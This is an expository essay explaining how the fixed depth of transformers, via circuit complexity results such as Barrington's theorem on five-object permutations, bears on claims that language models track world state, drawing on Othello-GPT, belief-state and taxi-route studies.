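# What the fixed depth of transformers implies for claims that language models track world state

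## What a language model computes and what it means to track state

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that processes text through a fixed stack of layers. Texts often describe situations that change as the text goes on. People leave rooms, money moves between accounts, and a program overwrites its variables. Researchers disagree about whether a program that predicts such texts well must also keep an up-to-date record of what they describe. Part of the disagreement concerns how many steps of calculation a transformer can carry out one after another. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, provides precise tools for studying this question.

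### Predicting the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given the start of a text, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. Suppose the text so far is "Cups 1 to 5 hold A, B, C, D and E. Swap cups 1 and 2. Swap cups 2 and 3. Swap cups 1 and 5. Cup 1 now holds". A good model would put most of the probability on E.

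Models acquire this ability mainly in pretraining, the long first phase of training on existing text. An algorithm computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it calculates, to reduce the average penalty. The penalty depends only on the probabilities, so a record of which letter is in which cup can lower it only by improving the model's predictions.

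### The path through the layers

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of a transformer. An input step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. Each layer then computes a new vector for every position in two stages. In the first stage, called attention, the layer computes a score s_j for position i and every position j from the first up to i. It converts these scores into weights e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k), which are positive and add up to one, and sums information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the second stage, a small network processes the result at each position separately. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector at position i into probabilities for token i + 1.

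Attention in a language model covers only the current position and earlier ones, a restriction known as causal masking. The vector at position i after layer l, written h(i, l), therefore depends only on the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 through i, which are h(1, l−1), ..., h(i, l−1). Vectors in the same layer don't depend on one another, so the hardware can compute them all at once, but it has to compute the layers in order.

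A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. Its depth is the number of computational steps that must happen one after another, and in a transformer the number of layers determines the depth. Doubling the length of the text doubles the number of vectors in each layer and roughly quadruples the number of attention scores, but adds no layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the pass as a circuit that gets wider with longer input but never deeper. With L layers, information takes at most L steps to get from a token to a prediction.

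Later positions can use what the network has computed at earlier ones, but a result that first appears in layer l is available to them only from layer l + 1 upward. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates this limit with a story about a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The paper draws on experiments by Lepori and colleagues in which Google's Gemma 2 9B represented the bank as a river bank only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers at later positions still worked from the ambiguous word, so a question about a cash machine could draw an answer that fits a financial bank.

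Causal masking also makes pretraining efficient. The vector at position i contains no information from later positions, so one forward pass over a text of 1,000 tokens yields a prediction at every position, and the algorithm can score them all together. The input is always the real text, even where the model would have predicted something else. Every prediction scored in pretraining therefore comes from a single pass of fixed depth.

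Generating text takes repeated passes through the model. After each pass, the program picks a token from the predicted probabilities and appends it to the text for the next pass. The new token enters at the bottom of the stack, so every layer can use the information it records. Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model generates and then takes as input before it answers, relies on this access.

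### Five cups

The world state is the set of facts about a described situation that hold at a given point. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) define a state-tracking problem as one in which a text specifies a sequence of updates to the world and the task is to determine the resulting state. In the cup text, the state is the arrangement of the five letters.

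| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A | B | C | D | E |
| After swapping cups 1 and 2 | B | A | C | D | E |
| After swapping cups 2 and 3 | B | C | A | D | E |
| After swapping cups 1 and 5 | E | C | A | D | B |

In the table, the state after step t is a function of the previous state and the new input, which Mozer and colleagues write as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t). If a transformer applied this rule literally, it would compute each row from the previous one, at least one layer higher. A model with 100 layers would run out of layers after about 100 swaps. Other procedures solve the same problem with far fewer layers, so a model doesn't need one layer per swap.

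Some questions about the final arrangement need very little tracking. No swap touches cup 4, so a model can answer "D" by finding where the text first mentions that cup's contents. Cup 3 takes more work because the text never states that it holds A. The first swap moved A from cup 1 to cup 2, and the second moved it to cup 3, where it stayed. In a long list of swaps, tracing one cup's contents can involve a large share of the list. Mozer and colleagues similarly distinguish retrieving something from the context, which attention does very well, from maintaining a state that changes.

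The cups are one example of a wider class of problems. Merrill and colleagues give others: a Python program that swaps entries of a list, a group of friends who trade coins, and a chess game in which each move is written as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) study a video version in which identical cups slide around a table. They point out that if the cups look different, a viewer can find the right one in the last frame by its appearance, without following the moves. A text that restated the full arrangement after every swap would allow the same shortcut.

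### Permutations, groups and the word problem

A permutation is a rearrangement of positions, whatever they contain. Together, the three swaps make one permutation, which moves the contents of cup 1 to cup 3, of cup 2 to cup 5, of cup 3 to cup 2 and of cup 5 to cup 1, and leaves cup 4 alone. If the cups had started with V W X Y Z, the same permutation would have produced Z X V Y W.

Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations. Applying one and then another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. One of them leaves every object in place, and each has an inverse that undoes it. How the steps in a sequence are grouped doesn't affect the result. For example, merging the second and third swaps into a single permutation and applying it to B A C D E still gives E C A D B. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group, and the group of all permutations of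 five objects is S5.

The order of the steps does matter in S5. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while the reverse order gives C A B. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to recover the arrangement.

Half of the permutations in S5, 60 in all, can be made with an even number of swaps. These even permutations form a smaller group, A5, because doing one after another gives another even permutation. The first two swaps in the example combine into a member of A5, but adding the third gives a permutation outside it. A5 is the smallest nonsolvable group, and the limits of transformers depend on whether a group is solvable.

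The word problem for a group is to compute the product of a sequence g_1, g_2, …, g_n of its elements, where "word" means any string of symbols. For a list of swaps, the product is the overall permutation, which together with the starting arrangement gives the final state. The individual steps can be very simple. Liu and Lee allow only swaps of neighbouring cups, which are enough to produce every permutation. For example, exchanging cups 1 and 5 takes seven of these swaps.

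Tracking one ball does not take less depth than tracking all five. Merrill and colleagues note that a method that can find where one given ball ends up, for every possible list of swaps, is enough to solve the S5 word problem. Five such calculations, one for each ball, give the whole permutation, and they can run in parallel without adding depth.

With two cups, by contrast, the order of the swaps doesn't matter. Each swap reverses the arrangement, so the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even (its parity). Merrill and colleagues describe the same case as a world with a single light switch.

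### Circuits and the growth of depth

Complexity theorists study parallel computation with Boolean circuits. A circuit passes a string of zeros and ones through gates, each of which computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and the depth is how many of them lie on the longest route from an input to the output. A transformer closely resembles a circuit because it performs many simple operations at once in each layer and runs the layers in sequence.

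A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families that contain one circuit for each length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. Strobl and colleagues explain that n has no upper limit in this work because a maximum length would leave only finitely many inputs, and many of the distinctions between classes of problems would disappear. Since these results are about growth, we can't conclude anything from them by themselves about a text of 50 or 500 swaps.

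TC0 is the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Constant depth means that the number of layers of gates stays the same as the input length n grows, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Such circuits can still solve many problems, because majority gates let them count. In the two-cup problem, the input has a 1 for each step that swaps the cups and a 0 for each step that leaves them alone, so the cups end up swapped if the number of ones is odd. For every number k, a majority gate in the first level, with some of its inputs held constant, tests whether the input contains at least k ones. The next gates combine "at least k" with "not at least k + 1" to test whether the count is exactly k, and a final OR gate checks whether any odd k matches.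 A longer input requires more gates but no extra levels. The majority gates are essential, since constant-depth circuits of polynomial size with only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity.

NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length n. The five-cup problem belongs to it because regrouping the swaps, while keeping their order, doesn't change their product. A circuit can merge the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. That leaves half as many permutations, in the right order, and the circuit repeats the procedure until one is left. Eight swaps take three rounds, about a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. Each merger is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, which a small circuit of fixed depth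 can carry out, so the total depth is a constant multiple of log n. This depth grows very slowly, but it exceeds any fixed number of levels when the list of swaps is long enough.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, since two-input gates can count n bits in logarithmic depth. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains more than TC0, but this is unproven. The five-cup problem is the natural candidate for a problem in NC1 but not in TC0. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the S5 word problem is NC1-complete, so a constant-depth method for it would yield one for every problem in NC1. Göller and Manuel (2026) recall in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* that if the two classes differ, some problem solvable by a machine with a fixed, finite memory is in NC1 but not in TC0. The five-cup problem would be one example, and a machine can solve it with a memory of 120 possible states.

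*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, still listed the separation of the two classes as unproved when checked in August 2026, along with several partial results that would imply it. The year's advances in neighbouring areas have not supplied a method. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses Anthropic's computer-checked proof, released that November, that algebraic counterparts of the classes P and NP differ. He calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but adds that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

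Circuit classes describe what a network could compute with the best possible weights. Strobl and colleagues call this expressivity and distinguish it from trainability, which is whether training finds such weights. More training data cannot overcome a limit on expressivity, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that any real model has them.

To predict a text about a changing situation well, a model seems to need the situation's current state. Mozer and colleagues call tracking this state "an essential ingredient for language understanding and reasoning". But pretraining scores each prediction after a single pass of fixed depth, and if the standard conjecture is true, even a problem with only five cups can require a depth that grows with the length of the text.

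## The argument that predicting text requires an internal model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the argument its best-known form in 2023. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a network can predict the next token well only if it understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". In a public conversation with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, he called text a projection of the world. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as saying that a network that learns to predict text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he gave the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. Guessing the name takes some grasp of the plot, and Sutskever inferred that better guesses come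 with better understanding. In a talk in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding".

### The premises

These remarks are informal, but a more precise argument lies behind them:

1. Text comes from processes that have a state, such as a game, a journey or a row of cups.
2. Histories that leave the process in different states call for different continuations.
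3. A predictor with low loss, meaning a low average penalty, must respect those differences in its predictions.
4. So the predictor must compute something that distinguishes the states.

For example, suppose two texts both start with cups 1 to 5 holding A B C D E. In the first, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves B C A D E. In the second, the same swaps in the opposite order leave C A B D E. Both texts continue with "Cup 1 now holds", so the right next token is B in the first and C in the second. If the texts are equally common and a predictor gives the same probabilities after both, it does best by giving B and C one half each, since their probabilities can add up to at most 1. Its average penalty is then log 2, or about 0.69. Any predictor with a lower average penalty on this pair must give different probabilities after the two texts.

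This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because even an exact copy of the input would distinguish the two histories. To achieve low loss, the predictor must have sorted the histories by what is in cup 1 by the time it produces its output. It must also treat some different histories alike, since swapping cups 1 and 2 twice has the same effect as leaving them alone. These requirements apply only to what the text later mentions. If the only question that followed were about cup 4, which neither list of swaps includes, the predictor could ignore the swaps.

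### Three conclusions

People use the argument to support three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the model's predictions change when the state does. A stronger claim is that researchers can decode the state from the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute. The strongest is that the model updates the state step by step, computing each arrangement from the previous one and the latest swap.

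The premises support only the claim about output. A network could compute what is in cup 1 without representing the other four cups, so decodability needs separate evidence. Step-by-step updating needs further evidence, because a network might merge swaps in pairs, as the logarithmic-depth circuit for the five-cup problem does, and reach the final arrangement without going through the earlier ones in order.

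The term "world model" can refer to different claims. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a representation of a world that is ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. For the cups, every swap would have a matching operation that turns the representation of the old arrangement into the representation of the new one. A representation could have this property even if the network never carried out the operations one after another.

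### Decoding a game board

The classic evidence for decodability comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it traps in a line, so one move can change many squares. The training data contained only the names of the squares played. One version of the model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Another learned from four-fifths of a set of roughly 140,000 championship games, and the researchers held back the rest for validation.

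On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any game that began with it. The retrained model's error rate on the full test set was still 0.02%.

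They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input and predict the contents of each square. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20%. A probe with one extra layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the version trained on random games, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. So Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board. They counted illegal moves among the top predictions and legal moves missing from them as errors. In 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, they averaged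 0.06 and 2.59. The second set matters more because the model cannot have seen those boards in training.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe works after all if it labels discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, instead of black or white. Its accuracy reached 99.6%. Adding a vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the added vector.

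The activations also encoded which discs the latest move had flipped, which a step-by-step procedure would need to get from one board to the next. But Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer doesn't compute recursively. Updating the board once per move would require 60 layers for the longest games, and the network has eight. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves also often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough once few squares are empty, although altering the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage.

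Othello-GPT therefore supports the claims about output and decodability, but not the claim about step-by-step updating. It also provides little evidence about long histories, because the board starts with 60 empty squares, which limits a game to 60 moves.

### Distinctions that matter only later

At many points in a text, the next token doesn't depend on the state. After the two lists of swaps, the text might continue with another random swap instead of a question, and knowing the arrangement of the letters wouldn't help predict that swap. Why would a model trained to predict one token at a time represent the arrangement at such a point?

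*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes Sutskever's remark to Patel, calls the intuition "natural, but not formal", and offers a formal counterpart. One of its examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next digit is the random bit and the one after it is 0. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of the pattern, so the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 3/4. An observer who forgot which pair they had seen, because both give the same odds for the next digit, would predict the digit after that less accurately.

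A belief state is the observer's probability distribution over the hidden states of the source. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after a token x the new belief is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that the source, starting in state i, produces x and moves to state j. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, rescales the result to sum to one. For the cups, the starting arrangement is known, so the belief always assigns probability one to a single arrangement, and each swap's matrix rearranges the 120 possible states. Updating the belief over a list of swaps then amounts to solving the S5 word problem.

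Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, can predict optimally only if that state contains everything in the past that bears on the entire future, because the network cannot recover anything it drops. A transformer can go back to earlier tokens through attention, so it could in principle wait to extract this information until a prediction requires it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis.

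The experiments supported the hypothesis on a small scale. The researchers trained transformers on simple artificial sources and looked for a linear map from activations to the correct belief states. For one source with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern, which the map recovered. Another source had 36 distinct belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The information was spread over several layers, none of which contained all of it.

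So these transformers carried distinctions they didn't need for predicting the next token. But the sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. Shai and colleagues also say that they did not directly test whether the networks implement the updating rule, so their result, too, concerns what can be decoded from the networks.

### Near-perfect prediction without a coherent map

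A trained model only approximates optimal prediction. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied how much this gap matters in worlds with finitely many states, where the state determines which tokens are valid. A model that identifies the valid next tokens exactly after every possible history has recovered the rules of the world exactly, but one that is nearly right may have recovered almost none of them.

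"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of states. Sutskever's detective novel has a similar weakness as an argument about training. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects, going from a blind guess to certainty about the culprit lowers the average prediction loss by only 0.000016 nats per token.

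Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". Some models learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths on maps with distances perturbed to simulate traffic, and some from random walks. All of them did very well on the usual tests. The researchers added two more. Compression measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same place and have the same destination. Distinction measures whether it separates routes that lead to different states. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

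| Training routes | Valid next turn | Location decoded by probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Perturbed shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, since no model was perfect. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk model generated, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They also tested detours by replacing some of each model's choices with random valid turns. When each choice had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. For the random-walk model, 74% of routes were valid even when the chance was 75%.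 The Othello model trained on random games passed the same tests, while the one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) later examined the internals of the random-walk taxi model and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan's intersections and streets. Interventions showed that the model uses this map to navigate. A map reconstructed from a model's routes can look incoherent either because the internal map is wrong or because the mechanisms that locate the model on the map and guide it make errors. The result weakens the original finding for the random-walk model, though not for the models trained on shortest paths. It also separates the street map from the car's position, which the term "world model" tends to blur together. The map never changes, so a model can store it in its weights, but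 the position changes with every turn and the model has to compute it afresh for each route.

The training objective also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), transformers that also learned to predict their own next internal representation scored 0.71 on a version of the compression test, the highest of the methods compared. Their reconstructed map was more consistent with the real one. But accurate prediction alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the paths of planets very well. When the researchers adapted it to predict forces, the results followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

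### Agents that pursue goals

A separate line of argument starts from action instead of prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions in an environment with finitely many states. A goal can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query the agent can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

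√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals, that an action has a certain outcome at most k times in a series of attempts or that it does so more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal, so the value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of P. If P is one half, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075. The result requires goals that extend over several steps. The paper proves that if an agent cares only about the state right after its first action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

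*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites this theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. The theorem does show this under its assumptions, but by a world model it means the rules by which states change. The agent in the theorem sees the full state at every step, so it never has to work out the current state from a history, which is what makes the cup problem difficult. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose some actions at random. However, pretraining gives a language model no goals to reach, so neither theorem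 applies directly to language models.

### The unstated premise

All these arguments assume competence. Sutskever starts from a network that predicts well, Shai and colleagues from the theory of optimal prediction, and Richens and colleagues from an agent that seldom falls far short of the best possible result. Because the theorem about agents holds for any architecture, it doesn't establish whether a particular architecture can meet its conditions.

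The prediction argument therefore needs the further premise that the architecture can reach low loss on the text in question. Sutskever came close to this issue in the same interview with Patel, where he said that models are "bad at mental multistep reasoning" when they can't think out loud. The premise is plainly true for two swaps, but it is probably false for lists of arbitrary length if the model has to answer in a single pass, because fixed depth appears to rule out tracking the cups through arbitrarily many swaps. He and colleagues calculate, on a hardness assumption of this kind, that no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can output the correct final arrangement after a long random sequence of permutations much more often than one time in 60.

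## Why a transformer of fixed depth cannot follow permutations of five objects at every length

One theorem shows that threshold circuits of constant depth, which define the class TC0, can reproduce everything a transformer computes in a forward pass. Another shows that lists of permutations of five objects can encode every problem in the class NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists believe though no one has proved it, no transformer of fixed depth can follow such lists at every length in a single pass.

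### A forward pass as a threshold circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the theorem about transformers in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume that for an input of n tokens, the vector at each position and every intermediate result each fit into c log n bits, where c is a constant and the logarithm has base 2. That many bits can represent only 2^(c log n) = n^c different values, a number that grows polynomially with n. For 1,024 tokens and c = 2, that means 20 bits and about a million values.

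A circuit can compute any function of a value of c log n bits by looking up the answer in a table. It has one AND gate for each possible input, wired to output 1 for that input alone. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the AND gates of all inputs for which that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates that negate input bits, the circuit has three levels and roughly n^c gates, however complicated the function is. Tables like this can replace the input step and the small network that processes each position separately. The attention score for a pair of positions depends on two vectors, so its table has n^(2c) rows, which is still polynomial in n.

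A lookup table would be too large for the sums in attention, because it would need a row for every combination of the n values, about n^(cn) in all. The circuit instead adds the values using threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Each value is a floating-point number m × 2^e, stored as two short integers m and e. The circuit first multiplies all the values by the same large power of two, which turns them into integers. Because e has so few bits, these integers have only polynomially many bits. The circuit then adds them exactly and keeps the leading bits of the total.

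Merrill and Sabharwal rely on a classical result that n long integers can be added in constant depth. One way is to cut each integer into blocks of log n bits and add each column of blocks separately. In decimal, with blocks of two digits, 9876 + 8765 + 7654 + 6543 gives 98 + 87 + 76 + 65 = 326 on the left and 76 + 65 + 54 + 43 = 238 on the right, and 32,600 + 238 = 32,838. In the circuit, a column's total is always below n², so threshold gates can test every possible total, much as they count swaps in the two-cup problem. A bit worth 8 within its block feeds into each gate eight times. Each total fills at most two blocks, so the totals of the even-numbered columns fit side by side in one long number and those of the odd-numbered columns in another. These two numbers can then be added in constant depth.

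If a sum takes a levels of gates, one transformer layer takes 9 + 2a:

- three for the attention scores
- a for their total
- three to divide each score by the total and multiply it by a vector
- a for the weighted sum
- three for the small network

With three more levels for the input step, a model with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2a)L.

This formula does not depend on the length of the text. If a were 10, a 100-layer model would become a circuit of depth 2,903, whether the text had 50 tokens or five million.

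The tables work for any function, so details such as the activation function make no difference. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly limit the theorem to models that do not take their own earlier output as input. They also proved a partial converse, that some transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input includes a description of the circuit.

### Computing AND by moving cups

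The theorem about permutations comes from Barrington's 1986 doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, whose main result appeared in a journal in 1989. It refuted a 1983 conjecture by Borodin and colleagues about machines with very little memory. Barrington illustrates the conjecture with a chimpanzee that knows a fixed number of symbols, cannot count, and sees a row of black and white squares one at a time through a window. The chimpanzee follows a long list of simple instructions, such as moving the window to the left, or changing the current symbol from a to b if the square is black. According to the conjecture, no list of polynomial length would let the chimpanzee find out whether most of the squares are black. Barrington proved that five symbols are enough for this and every other problem in NC1.

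In the proof, Barrington represents "true" by a 5-cycle, a permutation that moves all five objects around a single loop, and "false" by the identity, which leaves everything in place. For example, the 5-cycle written (12345) moves the contents of cup 1 to cup 2, of cup 2 to cup 3, and so on, with the contents of cup 5 going to cup 1.

UMass' *Lecture 17*, a set of slides on the theorem, works through an example with the 5-cycles (12345) and (13542), whose inverses are (54321) and (24531). Two bits, p and q, each control two of the four steps in this table, and the steps run from top to bottom. A step does nothing if its bit is false.

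| Step | p and q true | Only p true | Only q true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| (12345) if p | E A B C D | E A B C D | A B C D E |
| (13542) if q | A C E D B | E A B C D | B D A E C |
| (54321) if p | C E D B A | A B C D E | B D A E C |
| (24531) if q | D C A E B | A B C D E | A B C D E |

If only one bit is true, its two steps cancel and the cups end as they began. If both are true, the other bit's steps get in the way of the cancellation. Composed from left to right, the four permutations give

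(12345)(13542)(54321)(24531) = (13254).

The letter A, for example, goes from cup 1 to cup 2, back to cup 1, then to cup 5 and finally to cup 3. Together, the four steps produce another 5-cycle, which encodes "p and q" the same way the inputs encode p and q. Mathematicians call a product of the form aba⁻¹b⁻¹ the commutator of a and b.

Larger formulas also need NOT. Suppose a list of steps produces the 5-cycle σ for "true" and the identity for "false". Adding σ⁻¹ at the end produces the identity for "true" and σ⁻¹, which is also a 5-cycle, for "false". Merging σ⁻¹ into the last step keeps the list the same length. OR can then be built from AND and NOT, because "p or q" means that p and q are not both false.

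Each AND needs particular 5-cycles as its inputs, but the lists for its two parts may produce different ones. Any two 5-cycles σ and τ differ only in how the cups are numbered, so some permutation θ satisfies τ = θ⁻¹σθ. Replacing every step g in a list with θ⁻¹gθ makes each θ cancel with the θ⁻¹ that follows it, so the list produces τ where it used to produce σ. It still produces the identity for "false".

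Each AND uses the list for each of its two parts twice, once forwards and once inverted, so its own list is at most four times as long as the longer of the two. A formula with d levels becomes a product of about 4^d permutations, which is 16 for "(p and q) and (r and s)" and about a million for ten levels. A circuit in NC1 has depth k log n for some constant k, and 4^(k log n) = n^(2k), so its list has polynomial length. Each permutation in the list depends on only one input bit, so a circuit can look up the whole list at once. If a constant-depth circuit could multiply permutations of five objects, constant-depth circuits could therefore solve every problem in NC1.

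The same construction works in an ordinary text about cups. It uses only even permutations, and any even permutation of five objects is the product of exactly four swaps, some of which may cancel, so each step can become four sentences of the form "Swap cups 1 and 2". If cup 1 starts with A, it still holds A at the end when the formula is false, but holds another letter when the formula is true, because the swaps then produce a 5-cycle, which moves the contents of every cup. Predicting the token after "Cup 1 now holds" can therefore require evaluating a formula whose depth grows with the length of the text.

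### Why four cups are not enough

With two cups, the order of the steps does not matter, so every commutator is the identity and the construction gives the same result for "true" as for "false". With three or four cups, order does matter, but the construction still fails after a few levels because every commutator is then the identity.

The commutators of a group and all their products form a subgroup, which may be smaller than the group itself. The same step can then be repeated on that subgroup. A group is solvable if enough repetitions leave only the identity.

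| Number of cups | Permutations left after each repetition | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 6, 3, 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 24, 12, 4, 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 120, 60, 60, 60, … | No |

For four cups, the first repetition leaves the 12 even permutations. The second leaves the identity and the three permutations that swap the cups in two pairs, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The order in which these four are applied does not matter, so the third repetition leaves only the identity. Three nested ANDs would therefore give the identity whether the formula was true or false. For five cups, the first repetition leaves the 60 even permutations, which make up A5, and every further repetition gives A5 again, so formulas can nest to any depth.

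Barrington showed that with three cups, a list that recognises one particular string of n bits, such as the string of all ones, must be exponentially long. With five cups, the construction recognises the string of all ones, which is the AND of n bits, in about n² steps. The thesis also gives strong evidence that every solvable group has limited power, and proves that any nonsolvable group can replace S5.

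For solvable groups, a circuit of fixed depth can follow the permutations by counting. With three cups, every permutation is a rotation by zero, one or two places, sometimes followed by a swap of cups 1 and 2. Each swap reverses the direction of all later rotations. The circuit can first work out, for all steps at once, whether the number of earlier swaps is odd or even. It then adds up the rotations, counting those after an odd number of swaps as negative, and takes the remainder after division by 3. This remainder and the parity of all the swaps give the final arrangement. Three cups therefore take two rounds of counting for a list of any length, and four cups need three rounds.

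The word problem of every solvable group is in TC0, a result that He and colleagues credit to Barrington and Thérien. The difficulty of the five-cup problem therefore does not come from its number of states. He and colleagues compare A5 with the turns of a dial that has 60 positions. Both groups have 60 elements, but for the dial a circuit only has to add up the turns and take the remainder after division by 60.

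### The lengths at which a model fails

Liu, Ash and colleagues combined the theorems about transformers and permutations in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). They consider machines with finitely many states that read one symbol at a time and move to a new state by a fixed rule. A transformer simulates such a machine at length T if it gives the correct state after every step for every possible sequence of T symbols. The machine is nonsolvable if its moves generate a nonsolvable group or a larger collection that contains one.

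Theorem 4 of Liu and colleagues covers transformers with O(log T) bits of precision, depth that does not depend on T, and width that grows at most polynomially with T. Unless TC0 = NC1, no such transformer can simulate a nonsolvable machine when T is sufficiently large. If one could, constant-depth threshold circuits could reproduce it and so solve the word problem and every other problem in NC1. A nonsolvable machine needs no more than five states, although Liu and colleagues put the minimum at 60, the number of elements in A5. A machine that tracks one ball through even permutations of five cups has only five states, and its moves generate A5.

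The theorem implies that for any model with a fixed depth, a fixed precision and a fixed limit on how fast its width may grow, there are lengths at which the model gets at least one list wrong. It does not imply that there is a length at which every model fails, because for any given length, a shallow network with exponentially many units could store the answer to every list, and a network of polynomial width needs only logarithmic depth.

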